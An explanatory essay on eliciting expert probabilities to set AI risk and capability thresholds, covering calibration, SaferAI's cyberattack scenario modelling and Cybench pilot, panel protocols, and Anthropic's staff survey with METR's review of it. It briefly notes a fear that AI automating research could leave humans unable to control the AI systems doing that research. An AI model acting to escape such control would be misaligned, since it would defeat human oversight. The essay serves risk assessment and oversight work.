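# Expert probability elicitation for estimating AI risk thresholds

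## What experts are asked to estimate, and what an interval means

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs about an uncertain quantity as probabilities. Engineers and regulators use it when they must make decisions before data are available. In AI safety, the quantity is usually the probability of a harm, such as a criminal group with access to a certain AI system carrying out a damaging cyberattack within a year. Companies and governments want these estimates because they must decide how capable a system can be before it is too dangerous to release without further safeguards, and most of the harms they fear have not happened yet. Experts normally give a best estimate and a range around it.

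### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is the highest level of expected harm, or probability of harm, that a decision maker will accept. For example, a release might be allowed only if it raises the yearly probability of a biological attack by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Older industries have long used risk thresholds, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite two examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per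 plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use these to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. Their reason is that society cares about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI, while developers can test capability, even though it is only a proxy for risk. A risk model connects the two by mapping the pathways that lead from what a system can do, through what attackers and defenders do, to a harm. The company looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold. Companies therefore use the probability estimates mainly in advance, to set the capability threshold, and at release their staff compare test results with it.

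Without a risk threshold, a company may unknowingly set its limits on biological and cyber capabilities at quite different levels of danger. Writing down in advance how much risk it will accept also makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more. But as Koessler and colleagues concede, a company that needs a low risk estimate to release a model has a reason to produce one. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing it. Because the estimates are so unreliable, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. A company with good reasons to distrust the estimates could even keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too lax. This is sensible advice for an honest company, but any other company could easily use it to justify keeping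 a lax threshold.

Many of the harms in question exist without AI, which complicates what the experts have to estimate. Baseline risk is the estimated risk if attackers had no help from AI. Uplift is how much access to an AI system increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task. Koessler and colleagues would usually set the risk threshold on the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also note that the baseline could instead include AI systems already in use. A company that uses this baseline will report a smaller increase for the same product.

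In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts from government, business, academia and civil society to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They clearly favoured letting risk thresholds inform deployment decisions (a mean of 1.22) and were less supportive of using them to set capability thresholds (0.56). They agreed strongly that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and were on average neutral on whether crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule (0.00). The mean for making thresholds quantitative or semi-quantitative was 0.62, but about a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed. Private-sector participants were neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the rest leaned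 in favour (0.70). The sample came largely from one network of policy experts, and the questionnaire did not cover whether thresholds are a good idea at all, so the figures are a rough guide to opinion among people already engaged with the subject.

Rules and company policies have moved towards risk estimates but generally do not require numbers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but allows verbal scores such as "moderate" or "critical". Signatories must also define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances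 AI Safety* describes risk modelling and estimation as a major advance on current practice. That seems fair for the modelling, but a score of "moderate" is little advance in estimation. Two other provisions bear more directly on elicitation. Developers must estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far, and may give a time range or a probability distribution. They must also apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a record of experts' past errors would help determine the margin.

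Developers' own frameworks have mostly used capability thresholds. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is a risk threshold stated in words. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) has a chapter on Risk Reports and provides for outside review of them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most published attempts to estimate risk stopped at measuring what models can do.

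### From a test score to a harm

Touzet and colleagues put the difficulty well: a capability score is an input to a risk model, and people keep treating it as the output. One formula that they report, from work by Wisakanto and colleagues, shows how much is missing:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, helps estimate the first factor, the probability that the system has the capability. It doesn't measure how many people want to misuse the system, whether they can get access to it, which targets they would choose or how well those targets are defended. Suppose tests establish the capability beyond doubt, so the first factor is 1. If the chance of serious misuse in a year is 10% and the chance that misuse leads to harm is 3%, the scenario has a probability of 0.3%. With the same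 test result but chances of 30% and 10%, the probability is 3%.

In a mature industry, accident records would supply the missing factors. With AI, the events are rare, and the worst of them have no precedent. The systems are also new, and records of attacks with last year's models are a poor guide to attacks with this year's. Few controlled studies have measured human uplift by comparing people working with and without an AI system, and laboratory volunteers are a poor substitute for determined criminals with months to spare. Even the baseline is often poorly known. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know how people use their models, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors. Experts are worth asking because they can combine all this partial evidence with analogies from other technologies. The asking needs care, though, because an estimate can't contain more information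 than the expert had.

Researchers have asked experts for such estimates since at least the early 1950s, when Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used repeated questionnaires to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their procedure became the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. In 1975 the reactor safety study WASH-1400, which Norman Rasmussen directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, broke nuclear accidents down into chains of component failures and gave each failure rate a range, using judgement where operating data were scarce. Three years later, a review committee under Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The Commission's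 next large study, completed in 1990, used a formal procedure to elicit experts' judgements. Work on AI risk now uses both questionnaires and the division of events into steps. In a 2025 study by Murray that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, then estimated the probability that attackers with such a model would succeed at one step of an attack.

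### What the numbers commit an expert to

An expert might estimate that the annual probability of an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a large city is 0.3%, with a 90% interval from 0.1% to 0.9%. The 0.3% is the median, which means the expert thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The ends of the interval are the 5% and 95% quantiles, so the expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 0.1% and a 95% chance that it is below 0.9%. The interval is called a 90% credible interval because the expert believes it has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

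These three numbers divide the expert's belief into four parts:

| True annual probability | Roughly one event in | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | more than 1,000 years | 5% |
| 0.1% to 0.3% | 333 to 1,000 years | 45% |
| 0.3% to 0.9% | 111 to 333 years | 45% |
| Above 0.9% | fewer than 111 years | 5% |

An expert who means this should be as willing to bet that the true value is above 0.3% as below it, and should think there is a 5% chance that it is above 0.9%. An expert who would not be much surprised by a true value of 2% has given too narrow an interval.

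The interval in the example is lopsided, since 0.9% is farther from the median than 0.1% is. It is symmetrical in ratios, with a factor of three in each direction, and people often think about small probabilities in ratios. If someone asks the expert for a single probability of an attack next year, the consistent answer is the mean of all the values the expert considers possible, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. The high values raise this mean above the median. With a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios) through these three points, the mean is about 0.37%. Other curves through the same points would give other means, because three quantiles do not determine the whole distribution.

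The example involves two kinds of uncertainty. The interval from 0.1% to 0.9% expresses epistemic uncertainty, the expert's ignorance of a fixed but unknown quantity, which better evidence can reduce. If a perfectly reliable source revealed that the annual probability was exactly 0.3%, the interval would vanish, but it would still be uncertain whether the attack would come next year, or at all in the next ten. The chance of at least one in a decade would be about 3%. This remaining uncertainty is chance variation between years, which statisticians call aleatory. Touzet and colleagues regard most of the uncertainty about advanced AI as epistemic. Following the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, they warn that a single curve of possible losses blends the two kinds so that readers can't separate them.

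The question has to define exactly what experts are estimating. An annual probability is in effect the share of years in which the event would occur if conditions stayed the same, but in AI conditions change. Unless the question specifies which conditions to assume, an expert may answer two questions with one interval, which then combines uncertainty about today's systems with guesses about next year's.

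A credible interval also differs from a confidence interval. A credible interval states what a person believes about one quantity, based on whatever evidence that person has. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that uses only the data and a statistical model, and whose intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time if the sampling were repeated many times. For example, suppose that 30 years have passed without an attack and that conditions were constant. The 95% upper confidence bound on the annual probability is then 9.5%, more than ten times the expert's upper limit. Lowering the bound to 0.9% from the attack record alone would take about 332 years without an attack. The expert's tighter figure must therefore rest on other knowledge, such as how attackers behave or how power grids fail, and is only as trustworthy as that knowledge.

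Whether an expert's intervals deserve trust depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If an expert's 90% intervals are calibrated, their hit rate will be about 90%. If it is only 60%, the intervals are too narrow. This form of overconfidence is called overprecision, and studies of experts repeatedly find it.

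One interval is not enough to detect the fault, and for an interval like this one, waiting to see what happens helps little. The probability of ten years without an attack would be 99% if the true annual figure were 0.1%, and 91% if it were 0.9%, so a decade without an attack would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Organisers therefore test experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. The results can also guide pooling, in which a rule combines several experts' distributions into one, by giving more weight to the experts who did well.

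## Writing questions that experts can answer

Organisers can test experts' calibration only on questions with definite answers, and "When is an AI system dangerous?" doesn't have one. One expert may think of amateurs running scams and another of a foreign intelligence service shutting down a port. They will give different answers even if they agree about everything the system can do. The organisers therefore have to describe the worry as a scenario, then ask about quantities in that scenario that each have one true value, even if nobody will ever observe it.

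### From a worry to a scenario

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a procedure for writing elicitation questions in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The organisers first fix the actor, the target, the type of attack, and the kind of harm and its unit, which in SaferAI's work on cyberattacks is dollars of economic damage per year. For actors, they use a five-level RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Existing lists of actors, targets and attack types yield 560 combinations, far too many to put to a panel. The organisers drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and prioritise those that are common in the historical record or that AI seems likely to change most. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this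 favours familiar attacks, but think novel ones are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, an assumption that is weaker for longer forecasts.

The next step is to break the path to harm into stages. In one SaferAI scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive messages tailored to particular employees of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group gains access, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. Six quantities describe this path, and multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups make four attempts each per year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of gaining access, then a 25% chance of getting malware to work, and then a 40% chance of reaching the group's goal. If each success causes $10 million in damage, the expected damage is $40 million a year.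 If AI raises the chance of getting malware to work to 50% and changes nothing else, the expected damage doubles.

Each probability assumes that the attackers have completed the earlier stages, and experts can easily overlook this. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and complete any stage 80% of the time, while the other half complete it only 20% of the time. The average success rate across all groups is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the averages for two stages gives 25%. But the groups that complete the first stage are mostly skilled, so 68% of them also complete the second, and the true chance of completing both is 34%.

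Before they ask experts about AI, the organisers set a baseline for every quantity from records of past attacks and case studies, and an outside expert reviews these baselines. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who disagreed with all three. But they had warned him that some values might be false, and the changes were large. One cut the attackers' chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%. The test therefore shows that a forewarned expert notices large errors, but not that he would have noticed a smaller one, such as 50% changed to 60%.

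### A ladder of test tasks

Experts' answers about a named AI model go out of date with the model. SaferAI instead asks about hypothetical models at several levels of ability. The organisers take a benchmark, rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard. For each task they ask: if this is the hardest task that the model can reliably solve, what is the probability that attackers with access to the model complete this stage of the attack? Joining the answers gives a curve that relates test results to probabilities. When a new model arrives, its developer tests it, finds the hardest task it reliably solves and reads the probability off the curve. The developer can also start with the highest probability it will accept and use the curve to find the matching capability threshold.

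The benchmark's tasks must be relevant to the stage in question, and researchers must accept the benchmark as a sound measure. The best models must still score well below the maximum, because otherwise the benchmark can't be used to distinguish between them. The tasks must also be ranked so that a model that solves a hard one can solve the easier ones too. In the SaferAI procedure, a model's "hardest" task is one it solves more than nine times out of ten, while usually failing at anything harder. The organisers encourage experts to infer what else such a model could do. This is reasonable, since no attacker needs to solve that exact task, but it leaves the most difficult part of the judgement to each expert.

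With 20 quantities and five levels, each expert makes 100 estimates per round, each with a best guess and a range. Murray and colleagues estimate that the work takes up to a month part-time for one scenario. They reduce the work by not asking about AI's effect on stages where attackers already succeed more than 85% of the time.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI had run a small pilot of the ladder nine months earlier. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the S&P 500 scenario but asked only about the malware stage, because that stage depends on coding skill, which several benchmarks measure. They chose Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately flawed programs to find a hidden piece of text. Each task has a first solve time, the time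 the fastest human team needed. For the five tasks in the pilot, these times ranged from 7 to 330 minutes.

The experts met online for two hours in two groups and followed the IDEA protocol, in which people estimate alone, discuss and then estimate again. They had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion. The organisers gave them a baseline of 25% for the attackers' chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had supplied in another study. They also told the experts to assume that the attackers could use the model freely. The pilot left out the separate question of whether attackers could get such access.

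Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend, and two left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two of the seven after later conversations confirmed that they had misread what they were asked. The published estimates of the chance of success were 30–35% with the models of that time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

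The raw answers look rather different from those ranges. These are the final estimates of the five experts whose answers are complete:

| Task | First solve time | Group A | Group B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (analyse a malicious script) | 7 min | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools (exploit a memory flaw) | 42 min | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable (get round an input filter) | 123 min | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
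| Just Another Pickle Jail (escape a restricted environment) | 244 min | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF (get past a web firewall) | 330 min | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

For the hardest task, none of the five estimates lies between 40% and 65%, so the published range describes a middle position that nobody on the panel held. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought that the puzzles were isolated problems, unlike messy real malware work, and that few criminals know how to get good results from a model.

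Some of the gap between the groups probably existed before they talked much. On the second task, after only one round of discussion, the first private estimates ran from 35% to 55% in Group A and from about 25% to 30% in Group B. Discussion then seems to have brought the estimates within each group closer together. On the fourth task, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues at 55% and 60%. A member of Group B wrote beside the last task that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to how closely it resembled a real network. The five final answers therefore provide less information than five independent opinions would, and perhaps not much more than two would.

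The difference affects where a threshold falls. Suppose a developer will accept at most a doubling of the attackers' chance, from 25% to 50%. If we draw straight lines between the points, the mean estimate reaches 50% at tasks with a first solve time of about 260 minutes. Group A's mean reaches 50% at about 190 minutes. Group B's mean never does, so by its estimates the developer would not need further safeguards for any Cybench result in this range.

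The ladder of tasks itself seems to have problems. The mean estimate falls slightly from the second task to the third, although the third took the fastest humans three times as long. One expert said that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative, and that plenty of advice on that sort of trick had already been published. Other participants felt some pressure to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Shuffling the tasks would have been an easy precaution. Two more people appear in the raw table for the first two tasks only, and are presumably the pair who left early. One of them lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which looks more like correcting a misreading than changing their mind about malware.

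Even the estimate for existing models depended on how they were tested. In the original Cybench tests, no model working without guidance solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. British and American government testers gave the models better supporting software and found that the models could solve most tasks with first solve times up to 32 minutes. A straight line between the pilot's first two means gives about 28% at 11 minutes and 33% at 32 minutes, and only the 33% falls within the published range.

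These model results are now out of date. In the spring of 2025, the best model on Princeton's *Cybench Leaderboard*, OpenAI's o3-mini, had solved 25% of the tasks. A year later, Anthropic reported in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved all 35 of the tasks the company was able to run, in each of ten trials. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models. The hypothetical system at the top of the pilot's ladder thus exists, but the panel's estimates don't quite fit it, because the experts had to assume that the model would fail at anything harder than Frog WAF. Cybench can't show where a model starts to fail if the model solves every task.

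Newer tests weaken Group B's case without settling the argument between the two groups. According to Anthropic, outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Such an attack links many steps, which Group B thought the puzzles failed to capture. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed on another one that imitated an industrial control environment. Murray and colleagues concluded from the pilot that more capture-the-flag tasks would not help, and that researchers should instead measure the stages of an attack more directly, for example through studies of human uplift.

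### How finely to divide the path

A panel can estimate the probability of one broad stage of an attack, such as "the attackers gain access", or of a dozen narrow ones. Narrow stages are easier to think about and match the narrow skills that benchmarks test. They also show where an attack usually fails, and so where a defence would do most good. But each division makes it easier to leave something out. If attackers have a 20% chance of getting in through deceptive messages and an independent 10% chance through a flaw in the company's software, their overall chance is 28%. A panel that considers only the messages will answer 20%, while an expert who answers the broad question from experience may have allowed for both routes.

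Murray and colleagues suggest five rules for dividing a path:

- Keep dividing until an expert can estimate each stage and every way in which AI might help has its place.
- Avoid stages whose outcome would send the attackers down a different path.
- Leave out anything that the attack could succeed without.
- Don't let the same failure count twice. If the attackers have a 60% chance of escaping notice and experts allow for it in two stages, the 60% becomes 36%.
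- Stop dividing when the choice of parts would add more error than it removes. This usually happens when there are data on how often a stage succeeds but not on how.

The last rule is the most useful, because organisers who follow it keep a stage whole where a track record exists. They also have to judge an error that they can't measure. Errors in the same direction compound quickly. If an expert sets each of the six quantities in the S&P 500 scenario 20% too high, the product is about three times what it should be.

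Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the pilot paper, has questioned whether it is worth dividing the risk into stages. He suspects that organisers would get more accurate estimates if they showed experts everything an AI model can do and asked directly for the median annual risk. Experts could then allow for effects that a chain of fixed numbers leaves out. For example, a profitable kind of attack attracts more attackers, and mounting losses make companies improve their defences. He also objects to treating agreement on narrow questions as a merit. If experts agree on every stage but not on the total, they disagree about how the stages combine, and this disagreement won't appear in the results because the organisers chose the risk model.

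SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. It also pointed to studies from 1988 to 1996, cited in a standard textbook on elicitation, in which people gave better estimates when they divided a question into parts. It conceded that these studies are old, that combining the parts might undo the benefit of dividing the question, and that its models ignore the feedback effects Roger described. But experts can't tell from a single overall figure which stage the risk comes from. SaferAI also worried that experts who answer the broad question would each have a different attack in mind. It would like to use both methods and compare the results, but has lacked the time and money.

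Nobody in this exchange could point to a direct comparison on AI risk, so the question of accuracy is open. SaferAI is right that a total alone is little help in deciding what to fix. But its worry that experts will have different attacks in mind applies to narrow questions too. The pilot covered a single stage, and two people's answers still had to be discarded. SaferAI's later work also suggests that Roger has identified a real weakness. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues had nine experts estimate every quantity in one ransomware scenario. The answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, all of which profits and better defences would change, than for the probabilities of success. They also varied more as the test tasks got harder. The study advises against using its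 exact figures for decisions.

A sensible compromise is to ask for the total first, so that the stages don't influence it, and then ask about each stage. If the estimates for the stages multiply to $40 million and the same experts' direct estimate is $150 million, the organisers can ask what the stages leave out.

### One question rewritten

Whichever level they choose, organisers can mistake different readings of a question for disagreement. Suppose two experts agree that a single attempt to plant malware works 25% of the time. One assumes that the attackers get one try and answers 25%. The other assumes four independent tries and answers 68%. Their answers differ only because they read the question differently, yet the gap is wider than the one between Groups A and B on the hardest task.

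The pilot's own question left room for this. It asked for the probability that the malicious actor would succeed in creating malware with the AI model, if the task shown was the hardest that the model could solve. Participants wanted to know how strong the defences were, how long the attackers had and how well they could use AI. They also asked whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, and in how many tries. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were answering under slightly different assumptions. A clearer version might read:

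> Imagine 100 criminal groups, each with the skills of a typical ransomware gang and a year's experience of using AI models. Each has just gained access to one employee's computer at a different S&P 500 company. The companies have security software on every machine and staff who watch its alerts day and night. Each group has free use of an AI model that solves Frog WAF, and every easier Cybench task, in at least nine runs out of ten, with one try per run. The model fails at most harder tasks. Each group makes one attempt to plant malware. How many of the 100 will get malware running on the company's network within 30 days and keep it running undetected for another 24 hours?

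| Unclear in the original | Settled in the new version |
|---|---|
| Does the model solve the task once or consistently, and in how many tries? | At least nine runs in ten, one try per run |
| How strong are the defences? | Software on every machine, staff on watch at all hours |
| How long do the attackers have? | 30 days |
| How many attempts do they make? | One per group |
| How well can they use AI? | A year's experience |
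| Is it enough to write the malware, or must it work? | It must run undetected for 24 hours |
| Is the answer for one typical group or an average? | A share of 100 groups |

The forecasters' 25% can't serve as the baseline for the new wording, because it answered a looser question and the share of groups that meet the stricter test without AI could be much lower. The organisers have to ask the panel the new question again with the AI model removed, and measure uplift from that answer. The new question is also narrower, so the result applies only to well-defended companies and a single attempt within a month. Estimating the risk to a small firm with no security staff would take another question.

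## Choosing the experts and running the panel

In the Cybench pilot, two groups of experts answered the same questions from the same material and gave very different estimates. A panel's answer depends on who its members are and how they exchange views, so the organisers have to decide both before anyone gives an estimate.

### Who sits on the panel

Subject specialists, such as people who investigate ransomware attacks, know which steps attackers find hard. Practised forecasters know less about the subject but are used to turning patchy evidence into probabilities, and they usually start by looking up how often similar things have happened. SaferAI's pilot used both, with the panel estimating what AI would add to a baseline that forecasters had already supplied. This split is reasonable because the baseline depends mostly on past frequencies, while estimating AI's effect requires knowing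 how attacks work.

The people who know an AI model best usually work for the company that built it. They have used it for weeks before release and have seen results that the company won't publish. But their salaries, shares and friendships are tied to the company. Outsiders can have interests too. A consultancy may hope for more work, and a campaigner may have a public position to defend, so organisers should ask every candidate to declare their interests. A panel can use what insiders know without relying on their judgement by having employees present the evidence and answer questions while outsiders give the probabilities.

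SaferAI's full procedure takes up to a month of part-time work, and few busy specialists will do that unpaid. Even the two-hour pilot produced complete, usable answers from only five of the 20 people invited. Paying experts a flat fee, regardless of their answers, makes them easier to recruit and keep. If the developer pays, experts who want to be invited again have a mild incentive to give answers it will like, so it is better if a regulator or a foundation pays.

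Organisers can also decide who learns which expert gave which answer. Hiding this from other panel members makes it harder for junior members to defer to the most senior one. Hiding it from the public lets experts give an alarming figure without being named beside it in a headline. Readers still need to know who was on the panel, so it is sensible to publish the list of members and all the answers without showing who gave which. On a panel of employees, it matters most whether the employer can see who gave each answer.

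The right number of experts depends on how far their errors overlap. If all the experts' errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging n experts is as precise as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, five experts are as informative as 1.7 independent ones, 16 are as informative as 1.9, and no panel of any size is as informative as more than two. If the correlation is 0.2, five are equivalent to 2.8 and 16 to four. Recruiting people with different training, employers and sources of information therefore helps more than doubling a panel of like-minded colleagues. The forecasting researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright recommend between five and 20 experts with varied knowledge for a Delphi panel. Workshops that use the Sheffield method usually have four to eight,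 because everyone has to take part in one conversation.

### How the main protocols run

Suppose five experts are estimating the chance that attackers get malware to work, and their first private answers are 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%. The median is 20% and the mean is 26%. Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method all start from private answers, but they differ in how they treat the expert who answered 60%.

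In a Delphi study, the experts never meet. They answer questionnaires in rounds, and between rounds the organisers send everyone a summary, which might show the median, the range of the middle answers (say, 15% to 25%), and the written arguments for going higher or lower. After two or three rounds, the organisers take the median or mean of the final answers. The method assumes that written arguments convey most of what experts can learn from each other, and that status and personality would distort the result of a live meeting. However, the experts can't question each other directly. An expert who answered 60% may move towards the middle just because the summary shows that most others gave lower answers, and a misreading of the question can go uncorrected through every round.

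IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Mark Burgman and colleagues developed it at the University of Melbourne, largely for environmental problems. The experts study the evidence and answer privately. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names and asks for the best arguments for high and low figures. In the example, the group might learn that the expert who answered 60% had assumed four attempts, not one. The experts then revise their answers privately. If the new answers are 12%, 18%, 20%, 20% and 25%, the organisers report their mean, 19%. IDEA is based on the assumption that discussion helps experts share evidence and clear up the wording, but that pressure to agree does harm, so the experts give their final answers privately and never have to reach a consensus.

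Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). The experts read a dossier of evidence, practise on a training question, and privately write down their judgements, which the facilitator turns into a probability curve for each expert. The group looks at the curves and discusses why they differ. It then agrees on a single distribution by asking what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the curves and hearing the discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to the group's answers and reads out what it implies, for instance a 5% chance that the true figure is above 45%. The group adjusts the curve until it accepts these implications.

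SHELF is based on the idea that a group can weigh arguments better than a formula can. An average of the first answers would give the mistaken 60% a fifth of the weight, while a SHELF group could ignore it once the misreading came to light. The imaginary observer also lets experts who still disagree accept the same result. Groups A and B of the Cybench pilot, with means of 72% and 38% for the hardest task, could have agreed that an observer who had heard both would be very unsure, and chosen a wide curve that covered both figures. But the result depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to stop a forceful member from deciding what the observer would think. The organisers should also publish the private curves, because a single curve doesn't show whether the experts shared the same doubts or held opposite views.

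### Agreement and accuracy

Discussion can bring experts closer to the truth and still make the panel's average worse. Suppose the true figure is 30% and four experts privately answer 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. Their average is exactly right. After a discussion they all settle on 40%. Two of them are now closer to the truth and nobody is further away, but the average is 10 points too high. The general rule is an identity:

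squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

Before the discussion, the individuals' average squared error and the variance of their estimates were both 250, so the group's average estimate had no error. Afterwards, the average squared error was 100 and the variance was zero, so the group's average estimate had a squared error of 100. Discussion improves the group's average estimate only if it reduces the individuals' average squared error by more than it reduces the variance.

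In 1999 Rowe and Wright reviewed 16 comparisons between Delphi panels and simple averages of independent answers. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and no different in two. It was also more accurate than ordinary meetings in five of eight comparisons and less accurate in one. However, many of the studies tested students on general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking specialists to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened.

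In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about geography and crime several times, and showed some of them the other students' answers between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group became no more accurate. However, they had seen only numbers, without reasons. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had an audience of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires answer questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then discuss them in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of private first answers.

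The contrast suggests that exchanging reasons helps, while exchanging only numbers mainly produces agreement. It is less clear how much this helps with AI risk. Someone estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower may remember a building about as tall, but no panelist has experience of how often criminals succeed with a model that doesn't exist yet. Panelists assessing AI risk probably gain most from discovering that they have read the question differently.

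The Buenos Aires result is also a reason to use several small groups that don't talk to each other instead of one large group. The pilot happened to use separate groups. If all its members had met in one room, they might well have converged on something near 50%, and nobody would have learned that they could just as easily have ended up at 38% or 72%.

### A survey of 16 employees

Some of the most consequential expert judgements about AI have come from panels with none of these protections. For its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could automate research and development. The company fears such a model could speed up technological progress enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or leave humans unable to control the AI systems doing the research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy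 for research in other fields.

Anthropic could no longer use its tests to rule out that the model could match an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, the model was at or near the maximum score on most of them. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled this out. The designer of the tasks had set that threshold by judgement, so even this test depended on an expert's estimate. Anthropic therefore relied on a survey in which it asked 16 members of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, a grade that Anthropic calls L4.

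Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. Staff said it couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

The choice of staff affected at least some of the answers. Anthropic had included people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs to get a more representative group. The respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. These estimates were more modest than those from earlier surveys, which had focused on the heaviest users. A representative sample is better for estimating how much the model helps a typical employee, but this survey was meant to rule out a capability. The heaviest users may be better respondents for that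 purpose because they are more likely to have found out what the model can do at its best, though they may also be more enthusiastic about it. Reporting the two groups separately would have shown how much the choice mattered.

### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, examined this part of the report in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It reported that five of the 16 employees had not initially chosen the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which Anthropic had disclosed when it released the model. Anthropic had messaged these five employees directly to clarify their answers. It said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR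 that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

Some of the five may well have misread the question, as two of the seven people who finished the Cybench pilot did. But Anthropic checked only the answers that implied higher risk. It would not have caught an employee who had misread the question in the other direction, so the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but never raise it. The messages also show that the organisers knew who had given which answer. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but noted that employees might find a low-risk answer easier to give in conversation than in a survey.

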